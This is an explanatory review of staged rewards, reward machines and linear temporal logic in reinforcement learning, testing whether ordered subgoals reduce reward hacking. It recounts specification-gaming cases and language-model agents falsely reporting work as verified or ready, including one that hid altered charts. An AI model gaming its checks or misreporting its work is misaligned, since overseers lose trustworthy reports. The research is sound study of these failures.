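# Specifying tasks as ordered subgoals: do stage-by-stage rewards reduce reward hacking or move it?

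## Ordered stages as a task description, and where errors can enter

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment such as a game or a simulated building. Over many attempts, called episodes, training shifts the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward. A person writes the code that computes the reward, and that code usually captures only part of what the person wanted. Some agents therefore learn to collect reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

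One response to reward hacking is to describe the task in more detail. The designer divides it into ordered subgoals and rewards the agent as it works through them, rather than only for the final result. A stage is the part of the task during which the agent pursues one subgoal. An agent that has to pass through the right stages may have fewer ways to cheat. But someone has to define each stage, detect when it is complete and set its reward, and an agent can exploit a mistake in any of these. So it is not obvious whether stages reduce reward hacking or only move it.

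The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes with the fourth action counts as 0.9³, about 0.73, and the same reward at the tenth action counts as about 0.39. Discounting makes the agent prefer quick routes. It also gives early rewards more weight than late ones, which matters when a designer rewards early stages.

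### Reward hacking, informally and formally

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) informally describes reward hacking as a policy performing well by the proxy reward, which the designer wrote down, but not by the true reward, which stands for what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes forms it takes in current language models, such as needlessly long answers, flattery, invented reasoning and, in coding agents, changes to the tests that check the code.

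The standard formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If it rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

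This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. The proof is short for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both, and an agent that tosses a coin to choose between these two can reach any return in between. Any other policy therefore has the same return as a coin toss with weight α under one reward and weight β under the other. If α and β differ, a coin with a weight halfway between them does better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. So α equals β for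 every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

If the list of policies is finite, then for any reward there is a second one that ranks the policies somewhat differently, does not give them all the same return, and does not form a hackable pair with the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues also warn that a hackable pair may never lead to hacking, although a pair that is not hackable rules it out.

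### Coffee, then office

The running example comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A robot on a grid representing an office floor must get coffee and then go to the office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trace one successful episode on a 12-by-9 grid. The robot starts at (4,6), steps left onto the coffee machine's square and picks up coffee, steps back to the right, and then moves down twice to the office at (4,4), where it earns a reward of 1.

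If the robot had walked straight down to (4,4), it would have earned nothing. The reward and the right action both depend on what happened before, not just on the robot's current square. The robot stands on (4,6) twice in this episode, and it should go left the first time and down the second. A policy that takes only the position as input has to treat both visits alike. If it always goes left there, the robot keeps moving back and forth between that square and the coffee machine, and if it always goes down, the robot arrives without coffee. Choosing at random would eventually get the coffee delivered, after a lot of wandering.

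A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine, that is, a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them. Its input at each step is the set of events that are currently true, where an event is a yes-or-no fact such as "coffee" or "office". Its output is a reward. For the coffee task three states are enough:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
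| No coffee yet | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | anything else | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | office | Done | 1 |
| Has coffee | anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

In the episode above, the events at the five moments are none, coffee, none, none and office. The machine starts in "No coffee yet", stays there at the first moment, moves to "Has coffee" at the second, stays there for the next two, and reaches "Done" at the last with a reward of 1. A visit to the office before the coffee changes nothing. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes the machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the initial state, F is the set of terminal states, δᵤ is the transition function and δᵣ is the reward function.

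The reward machine has no access to the grid, so a separate labelling function takes what just happened in the environment and returns the events that are true. On the grid, this function is a lookup that returns "coffee" when the robot stands on the coffee machine's square. Outside a simulation, it is a sensor, a piece of code or a trained model. Because such detectors make mistakes, as Parac and colleagues stress, some methods keep a stage belief, a probability distribution over the stages the task might be in.

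The agent needs the machine's current state as part of its input. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that when the policy takes both position and machine state, the reward depends only on things the policy can use, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on up to ten grid tasks at once, with stage rewards but without a description of the active subgoal. It did clearly worse than an agent that had both. The description probably also helped the agent tell the tasks apart, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the stage. Still, an agent that doesn't know its stage can fail simply because it is confused, and the failure can look like exploitation.

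### The same task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G x means that x always holds, F x that x holds at least once, now or later, and X x that x holds at the next step. The formula x U y ("x until y") means that y eventually holds and x holds up to that point. The coffee task becomes

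F(coffee ∧ F office),

where ∧ means "and": at some moment the robot has coffee, and at that moment or later it is at the office. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give this as the pattern for sequence tasks in general, with a taxi that collects a passenger and then delivers them.

To produce rewards from a formula, software first translates it into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events and tracks how much of the formula the agent has satisfied. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of automaton that also covers tasks without an end, such as moving a cube back and forth forever. An endless run counts as a success if it passes through certain accepting states infinitely often. For tasks that can finish, *Skill Machines* (2022) describes a simpler conversion into a reward machine, which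 gives a reward of 1 on the transition that completes the formula and 0 otherwise. Applied to the coffee formula, this gives almost exactly the reward machine in the table. The two differ only when the coffee machine is inside the office. In that case, getting coffee satisfies the formula immediately, while the reward machine in the table only moves to "Has coffee" and gives the reward one step later. The difference is trivial here, but two descriptions of the same task can easily disagree in a case nobody considered.

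*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes formulas, which describe what should happen, from reward machines, which describe how to reward it. The thesis calls reward machines less expressive because they cannot state conditions on infinite sequences. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) points out that they do cover LTL over finite sequences, which is enough for coffee delivery.

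Littman and colleagues give an example of why a designer might start from a formula instead of a reward. An agent can take a route that always reaches the goal but passes through one bad state, or a risky route that avoids bad states with probability 1 − p and traps it in one forever with probability p. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the risky route is right for every p below 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.8, the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in a bad state incurs a penalty r. When p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 leads to the right choice. When p is 0.3, no penalty does, because raising r lowers the expected return of the risky route more than that of the other route. The formula ¬bad U goal ("not bad until goal") fits both cases without tuning. A reward can also handle both if it can depend on whether a bad state has already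 occurred, because it can then penalize only the first one.

Reward machines also have that memory, but it is not always enough. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe a robot that patrols four corner rooms and earns a reward for each round. A dangling wire blocks the short route. The robot can take a long detour or try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of disabling itself. Under discounting, the benefit of shorter rounds outweighs that risk, so an agent that maximises return tries to fix the wire. The machine tracks every stage of the patrol correctly, but its rewards still lead the agent to risk ending a patrol that the designer wanted to continue.

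### Who writes the stages

An advantage of writing the formula or the machine by hand is that others can read it before training starts, but writing it is harder than it looks. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people to translate English sentences into LTL. Students who had taken classes on LTL got 47% of their answers wrong, and researchers with prior exposure to it got 28% wrong. These rates probably overstate everyday error, since the questions had already caused mistakes in an earlier round. Even so, the sentences were short and described only three coloured lights or the parts of a toy locomotive.

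A language model can write the reward machine instead of a person. In ARM-FM, a model receives a task in plain English and a picture of the environment. It produces the reward machine, the Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each stage. A second model criticises the draft, and a person may correct it. People can inspect the output as easily as a handwritten machine, but this only helps if they do, and the code that detects events needs as much scrutiny as the list of stages.

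Stages can also be learned or described in ordinary language. Parac and colleagues use a program to infer the reward machine from event records of the agent's own episodes, and a person can still read the result. Looser approaches have no reward machine. Instead, a language model generates goals in words, or a trained model scores how well the agent is doing. Creus Castanver and colleagues object that these approaches usually leave the designer with an opaque reward model. Such a system may have no explicit list of events to check, and the same model can determine both what the stages are and whether the agent has completed them.

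### Five places for an error

Whoever writes it, a staged description specifies what counts as an event, the task's stages, their order, their timing, and the reward for each stage. Later sections use these five elements to locate failures.

An event can be defined incorrectly even if everything built on that definition is correct. In the simulated office, "coffee" means that the robot is on the coffee machine's square, and the simulation gives it a cup at that moment. In a real kitchen, the machine might be empty. If the labelling function checks only the robot's location, the robot can stop at the empty machine, move on to the office and collect its reward without any coffee.

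The list of stages can be incomplete. The task as written ends when the robot enters the office with coffee. If the person there wanted the cup on the desk, the description lacks a stage for putting it there, and a robot that stops in the doorway earns full reward. The description can also omit conditions that should hold throughout the task. In the original example, the floor has decorations that break when the robot steps on them. Toro Icarte and colleagues add a rule that ends the episode without reward if that happens. Without this rule, breaking the decorations would not reduce the robot's reward.

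Order is easy to get wrong even with two subgoals. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) consider the instruction to "visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not imply an order. If it does, an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office). That formula is also true of a robot that goes to the office, then to the kitchen, and back to the office. For coffee delivery the extra visit is usually harmless. But if the robot must not disturb anyone until it has the coffee, the formula needs another clause, ¬office U coffee, which keeps the robot out of the office until then.

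"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a cup of coffee that arrives three hours later satisfies the coffee formula as well as a hot one does. Discounting reduces the reward for late delivery but does not forbid it. Hahn and colleagues consider a robot that fetches both mail and coffee, and would have it get the mail first so that the coffee does not go cold. This ordering substitutes for a time limit, but it fails if the walk from the coffee machine to the office is itself too long. Timed variants of LTL can express the limit directly. *MightyPPL* (2025) includes a pattern in which a robot must visit a series of places in order within a given number of time units.

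Errors can also enter through the rewards. Suppose a designer encourages the first stage by giving a reward of 0.5 on every step where "coffee" is true. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stays at the machine forever collects 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5. A robot that picks up the coffee and delivers it three steps later collects 0.5 plus a discounted delivery reward of 0.73, or about 1.23. Giving the reward only on the transition from "No coffee yet" to "Has coffee" removes the incentive to stay. Under stated conditions, so does potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward equals the discounted change in a score assigned to states. A milder problem appears when each stage has its own policy and its own bonus. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that the policy for the coffee stage sends the robot to the nearest coffee machine even when using another one would make the whole trip shorter. This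 is inefficient, but it isn't reward hacking because the coffee still arrives.

The five categories overlap. For example, one could blame the robot in the doorway on a missing stage or on a careless definition of "office".

### What "reduced" and "moved" would mean

Describing a task as ordered stages may leave an agent with fewer ways to earn reward without achieving the result, or it may give the agent different ones. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability cannot settle this on its own, because nearly every staged reward is hackable under it. For example, a staged reward might give a robot 0.5 for picking up coffee and 0.5 for delivering it, when the designer values only delivery, at 1. Without discounting, a robot that delivers in four episodes out of ten and otherwise stays put averages 0.4 by either measure. A robot that always picks up the coffee and never delivers it averages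 0.5 by the staged reward and 0 by the designer's. This reversal in ranking makes the pair of rewards hackable, even though a robot that earns the maximum staged reward delivers every time.

Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition is less strict. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than some reference policy. The half-and-half coffee reward is not hackable under this definition. The definition is closer to what a designer cares about, but real training often stops before reaching the best policy, and it could plausibly stop when the robot has learned only to pick up coffee.

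To test whether stages reduce reward hacking, one can train the same agent on the same task twice, once with stages and once with reward only for the final result, and check whether the coffee reached the office by some means that plays no part in the training. Reward hacking is reduced if episodes with high reward and no coffee become rarer while deliveries do not fall. The second condition matters because an agent that has learned nothing does not hack either. Hacking has moved if one kind of false success replaces another, for example if the robot no longer arrives empty-handed but has learned to hold an empty cup in front of the camera that detects coffee. This change can't be detected from the staged reward, which is high in both cases, or from faster learning, the main benefit that Toro Icarte and colleagues set out to demonstrate for reward machines.

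## Recorded cases of agents exploiting a checkpoint or subgoal

Since at least 1998, researchers have reported agents that earn reward for progress without getting closer to the intended result. The reward usually looked fine, and people found the problem by watching the agent or reading through its episodes.

### Paying twice for the same progress

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the rest.

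Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a smaller problem to show why circling earns reward. Every step loses 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat the pair until it has earned more than the goal is worth. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth less than 6, while going to a goal four steps away is worth about 78. Circling is therefore not always the best policy, but the bonus still rewards it, and an agent that has never reached the goal has had no chance to learn that finishing earns more.

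Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that are not potential-based. With potential-based shaping, if a step forward gains 3, the step back loses 3.

The error in the bicycle task was in the reward. Requiring the agent to balance before riding would not have helped, since it was already doing both. If the agent had instead been rewarded once for each of a series of distance marks, passed in order, circling would probably have earned it nothing more after the first lap.

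OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar mistake in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing, but their agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

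Here the reward was wrong because the agent could collect it again each time a target reappeared. The list of stages was arguably wrong too, since it left out progress towards the finish. A strict order would have helped, because if each target gave a reward only after the previous one along the course had been hit, the three in the lagoon could each have given a reward at most once. The labelling function would then need a separate label for each target, and the agent would still need an incentive to cross the finish line.

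*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, points out that the course layout also mattered. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the agent would probably not have learned to circle, so a designer can't find this kind of mistake by reading the reward code alone.

Their collection includes a case similar to the boat from StarCraft II, a war game. The designers rewarded agents for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. One faction's shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then attacked again instead of destroying the units. Ordering subgoals would not have helped because damage is a running total with no stages. The designers needed a reward that counted each shield point only once.

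### Events that occurred without the result

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated robot arm has to reach for a red Lego brick, grasp it and stack it on another. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) recount in *Specification gaming* that one agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the agent was not touching the brick. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

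The definition of the event was wrong, because a brick's bottom face is raised both when the brick is stacked and when it is upside down. Requiring a grasp first would have ruled out a simple shove, but the arm could still have gripped the brick, turned it over and let go. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They warn that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

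People can also misjudge whether an event has happened. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it held nothing. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

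The Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) had a much longer list of subgoals. OpenAI first trained it to imitate human players from online videos, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for every item in the sequence that leads to a diamond pickaxe. An early item is the crafting table, which a player needs to make a wooden pickaxe.

Dharna and colleagues describe how the agent got credit for items it had not made. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the uncrafted item appears in the inventory. The item is unusable, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way and then had no real table for making the pickaxe. The researchers thought this was the main reason training did not get as far as the pickaxe.

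A strict order would not have prevented the trick, because a reward machine that used the same inventory check would have moved on to the next stage and left the agent stuck there. The later stages did provide a partial check, since a false table can't be used to make anything else. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent that can already craft properly gives up the trick, because the trick earns much less over the whole episode. The problem also did not appear when training started from a version of the agent that had specialised in the first few minutes of human play. The lasting harm from the faulty event therefore depended on whether the agent could already reach the later rewards.

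Subgoals in this task caused trouble even when the agent really completed them. The fastest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down after making the wooden pickaxe, but that leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs for the stone pickaxe. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* calls the reward "deceptive" for this reason. As with the robot that went to the nearest coffee machine, this isn't reward hacking, because the agent does collect the cobblestone it is rewarded for.

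### The NetHack agent and the false Oracle

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. In the Oracle task, a standard test for learning agents, an agent receives a reward of 50 for finding a character called the Oracle several levels down. An agent that explores at random almost never gets there, so it learns nothing from the reward alone.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward that came from a language model. They collected messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens.", from the episodes of earlier agents. They showed these to the language model Llama 2 in pairs and asked which was the better sign for a player, with the option of choosing neither. From the answers they trained a reward model that gives each message m a score r(m). The agent received

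r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) was at least a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise,

where N(m) is the number of times the message had already appeared in the episode and β sets how quickly repetition reduces the reward. Training used a weighted sum of this reward and the 50 points for the Oracle. Dividing by N(m)^β makes it less profitable to repeat one rewarding event, which is a sensible precaution against the sort of loop that the boat found.

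Klissarov and colleagues reported a success rate of about 30% in 2023 (Dharna and colleagues give it as 40%) on a task where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. When the researchers inspected the agent's behaviour, they found that it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to wait there, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agent then approached another monster and, instead of attacking as usual, stayed close and tried to survive. If the monster took on the Oracle's appearance before the hallucination wore off, the task's check counted the Oracle as found.

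The check looks for the Oracle next to the agent, but it relied on what the game displayed, which the agent could change. The reward from the language model also helped the agent find the trick. Agents trained on that reward alone survived longer and killed more monsters, and the trick needs both abilities. An agent trained only on the 50 points never discovered it.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to bad behaviour together. The name seems to slightly understate the problem with the goal check, which had the same fault when it was the only reward, but no agent was then good enough to trigger it.

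When the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, their method still performed well, though its success rate was lower. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing much of their meaning, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, even though the faulty check was still in place. So a designer who finds no exploitation in one training run can't conclude that the check is sound.

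The error was in the event that counted as success, and a strict order of stages would not have corrected it. Requiring the agent to reach the right level first would have stopped it from finishing on the first level, but it could still have eaten a mold on the right level and waited for a false Oracle.

### Language-model agents that report steps as done

Agents built on language models sometimes make false reports about their own work. OpenAI documented one case in its system card, a safety report, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went to selected partners in June 2026, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. While updating an internal research draft, the model wrote that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. OpenAI's monitor, which judges the model's written reasoning, concluded that the model knew the claim was false. When someone challenged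 the claim, the model found that the script had set the result to the known target value instead of computing it from the integral.

The steps were in the right order (compute, verify, then write it down), but the evidence for "verified" was a sentence that the agent wrote itself. Ordering the steps helps only if something else, such as a log of the script's output, shows that each step happened. A process reward, which scores individual steps of a model's work, would need the same evidence. The agent certainly reported a false completion, but calling it reward hacking is an inference, because the incident doesn't show whether a reward in training taught the model to do this.

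OpenAI's estimates of how common such behaviour is are mixed. In simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, though OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. That category also includes deleting data and bypassing security controls. But in simulated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting whether work was complete.

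*Why do models task game* describes a test built to provoke false completion. The agent, DeepSeek v4 Pro, had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. If it succeeded, it was to mark its code change as ready for review. Otherwise, it was to leave the change as a draft and undo it. A script on the agent's machine measured the drawing time and compared the charts with the released version. The automatic checks that decided whether to accept the change didn't cover the drawing time or the chart comparison.

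In one run the agent cut the time to 143 milliseconds, but only 7.7% of the output matched the released version. It had noticed earlier that the automatic checks would miss such a difference, and had decided not to exploit this. After undoing all its work and starting again, it marked the change as ready anyway, and its description did not mention the altered charts. This pattern appeared in 2 of 77 runs.

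The task description was partly to blame because it never explicitly said that the charts had to stay the same. But the agent seemed to understand this requirement, since it had twice reversed changes that altered the charts. Requiring the agent to meet the speed goal before submitting would not have helped, because the agent itself decided whether it had succeeded.

### From single cases to rates

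A case report proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, and *AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes, but neither collection includes a count of the agents that completed their stages as intended. People also tend to write down behaviour that surprises them, so these collections would look much the same whether one staged task in ten went wrong or one in ten thousand. The 2 in 77 runs is a rate, but it covers one model on one task that the researchers designed to encourage exploitation.

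Later accounts of a case can also change its details. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward given to the agent, but OpenAI had used the game's own score.

Most of the cases also lack a comparison. OpenAI did not report rerunning the boat race with the targets in a fixed order, so we can only infer from the game's rules that a fixed order would have kept the boat out of the lagoon. Klissarov and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by changing the goal check and the prompt separately, but they did not compare staged and unstaged versions of the Oracle task.

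## What can be proved about rewards for progress

Case reports show that some agents exploit some staged rewards. A proof can cover every policy an agent might learn, and its calculations often show which part of the reward makes the exploit possible. A task small enough to work out by hand is a good place to start.

### Paying for each flag

Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot on a grid that must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the robot completes the task or touches the yellow flag. They compare three policies:

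- The blue-only policy collects a blue flag at step 10 and then runs out of time before reaching the orange one.
- The finishing policy collects the orange flag at step 16 and another blue flag at step 20.
- The yellow policy walks straight into the yellow flag at step 5.

Kwon and colleagues get rewards from the formula by translating it into an automaton and giving each automaton state a distance from completion. The distance depends on how many combinations of events would move the automaton forward. With three events there are eight combinations. Once the robot has one flag, four of the eight include the missing flag, so the distance is log₂(8/4) = 1. At the start the distance is log₂(8/2) = 2, because two of the eight include both flags at once. The robot can't reach both flags at once on this grid, because they stand on different squares, but the distance is calculated from the formula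 and doesn't depend on the map.

The simplest scheme rewards the robot whenever it reduces the distance, so each flag earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the blue-only policy has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. The finishing policy has 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, about 0.34, and the yellow policy has 0. A robot that maximises this return takes the nearby blue flag and never completes the task.

Discounting causes the wrong ranking, since without it the finishing policy earns 2 and the blue-only policy earns 1. With discounting, the finishing policy does better if γ¹⁵ + γ¹⁹ is greater than γ⁹. Dividing by γ⁹ gives γ⁶ + γ¹⁰ > 1, which holds once γ exceeds about 0.915. A designer can therefore correct the ranking by raising γ, but the value needed depends on the map. If the finishing policy needed 60 steps to reach the orange flag and 64 to reach the blue one, with a longer time limit to match, γ would have to exceed about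 0.987.

Kwon and colleagues then try a reward that also penalises the robot for staying in the same stage. Each step without progress costs η times the current distance, and each flag earns 1 − η. With η = 0.1, a step costs 0.2 before the first flag and 0.1 after it, and a flag earns 0.9. After discounting, the returns are:

- Blue-only: −1.225 for the nine steps before the flag, +0.349 for the flag and −0.277 for the remaining steps, or about −1.15.
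- Finishing: −1.588 for the fifteen steps before the orange flag, −0.050 for the three steps between the flags and +0.307 for the two flags, or about −1.33.
- Yellow: −0.688 for four steps and nothing for the fifth, or about −0.69.

The robot now earns the highest return by running into the yellow flag, the one thing the task forbids. Raising γ does not correct this. Even without discounting, the returns are −2.4, −1.5 and −0.8, and the yellow policy still has the highest.

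The penalty has this effect because it stops when the episode ends, and the yellow flag ends the episode soonest. The flag sends the automaton to a dead end with a distance of 15, where each further step would add a penalty of 1.5, but the episode ends before the robot takes one. If the episode continued to step 25, the yellow policy's return would be about −8.47. A smaller penalty wouldn't make finishing the best policy. At γ = 0.9, the blue-only policy is the best of the three if η is below about 0.045, and the yellow policy is the best if η is above it.

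In both versions, the events are correct and the automaton tracks the stages properly. Only the size and timing of the rewards are wrong, and adding the penalty replaced one bad policy with another.

### Raising the reward for the next stage

Kwon and colleagues' repair adjusts the distances during training. After a set number of episodes, the software checks how often the robot completes the task. If the robot succeeds too rarely, the software finds the most advanced stage that the current policy reaches and adds a constant θ to the distance of that stage and of every stage further from completion. Moving past the stage where the robot got stuck then earns a much larger reward.

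Suppose the robot has learned the blue-only policy and θ is 100. The distance rises from 2 to 102 at the start and from 1 to 101 after one flag, but stays at 0 at completion. The first flag still earns 1, but the second now earns 101. The finishing policy's return rises to 13.85, and the blue-only policy's stays at 0.39. In the version with a penalty, the software also divides η by θ at each update. The returns are then 12.97 for finishing, −0.52 for blue-only and −0.35 for yellow.

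The yellow policy still has a higher return than the blue-only policy there, so the repair puts the right policy first but leaves the other two in the wrong order. One update may also be too few. If the robot had learned the yellow policy first, as the original penalty encourages, the first update would raise the reward for the first flag and make the blue-only policy the best of the three. By the same rule, it would take two more updates before finishing gave the highest return.

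Kwon and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of updates, there is an optimal policy that gets as far through the task as any policy can. They measure this by the most advanced stage the policy can reach, regardless of how often it gets there. If the environment involves chance, a policy that completes the task in one episode out of a hundred counts as having got all the way. The theorem therefore rules out an optimal policy that has no chance of finishing when finishing is possible, but it does not guarantee that an optimal policy will finish reliably.

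### Extra rewards that cancel

Potential-based shaping takes a different approach, in which the extra rewards cannot change the ranking at all. The designer assigns a score Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s, where the state includes the current stage. A step from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

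[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The potential of s₁ appears once as γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), and the same happens with every other state between the first and the last. After cancelling, the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, which the agent does not control. The other term depends on when and where the episode ends, so it could change how policies rank. The designer removes it by setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, whether the agent succeeded, failed or ran out of time. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. In a task that never ends, the other term vanishes if the potential is bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards 0.

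For the flag task, let the potential be minus the distance. It is −2 at the start, −1 after one flag and 0 once the episode ends. A step without progress gives a reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 before the first flag and 0.1 after it. Collecting the first flag gives 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The step that ends the episode gives 2 if the robot has no flag and 1 if it has one. The table shows the discounted sum of these rewards for each of the three policies.

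| Policy | Steps without progress | First flag | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-only | 1.494 | 0.426 | 0.080 | 2 |
| Finishing | 1.638 | 0.226 | 0.135 | 2 |
| Yellow | 0.688 | 0 | 1.312 | 2 |

The totals are equal, apart from rounding, although the robot earns them at very different times. If the designer also gives a reward of 1 for completing the task, the finishing policy's return rises to about 2.14 and the other two stay at 2. A robot that wandered in circles for 25 steps, like the agent on the bicycle, would also get 2.

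The guarantee is only relative to the designer's original reward. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their PlatoLTL method, which uses this kind of shaping. Their underlying reward is discounted, which favours early completion, so the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Shaping preserves that bias, and it would also preserve a loophole in the check for completion.

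Shaping also cannot express a preference that the original reward lacks. The blue-only policy and the yellow policy both have a return of 2, since neither completes the task. If a wall blocked the way to the orange flag, no policy could complete the task, and a robot with shaping would have no reason to prefer a blue flag to the yellow one. Kwon and colleagues designed their reward partly for such tasks, where they want the robot to do as much as it can. To get that behaviour, a designer has to give up the invariance and reward partial progress, which brings back the problem of how large that reward should be.

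### The spike at an early crash

The proof compares whole episodes, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned what rewards to expect from the rest of an episode. In the flag task, crashing into the yellow flag earns an immediate reward of 2, collecting a blue flag earns 1.1, and an ordinary step earns 0.2. Once the agent has learned what future rewards to expect, its estimates show that the alternatives to crashing add up to the same total. An untrained agent estimates all future rewards at about 0, so it rates crashing highest.

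Cloete and colleagues observed this effect when they tested a potential that depends only on the automaton. The potential is the negative of the return an agent would get from each automaton state if it could trigger any transition at every step. For a sequence with d transitions left, this is −γ^(d−1). A step that advances the automaton then earns no extra reward, because γ × (−γ^(d−2)) + γ^(d−1) = 0. A step that leaves the automaton in the same state earns (1 − γ)γ^(d−1), a small reward that grows as the agent nears completion. Ending the episode by any means earns γ^(d−1) at once.

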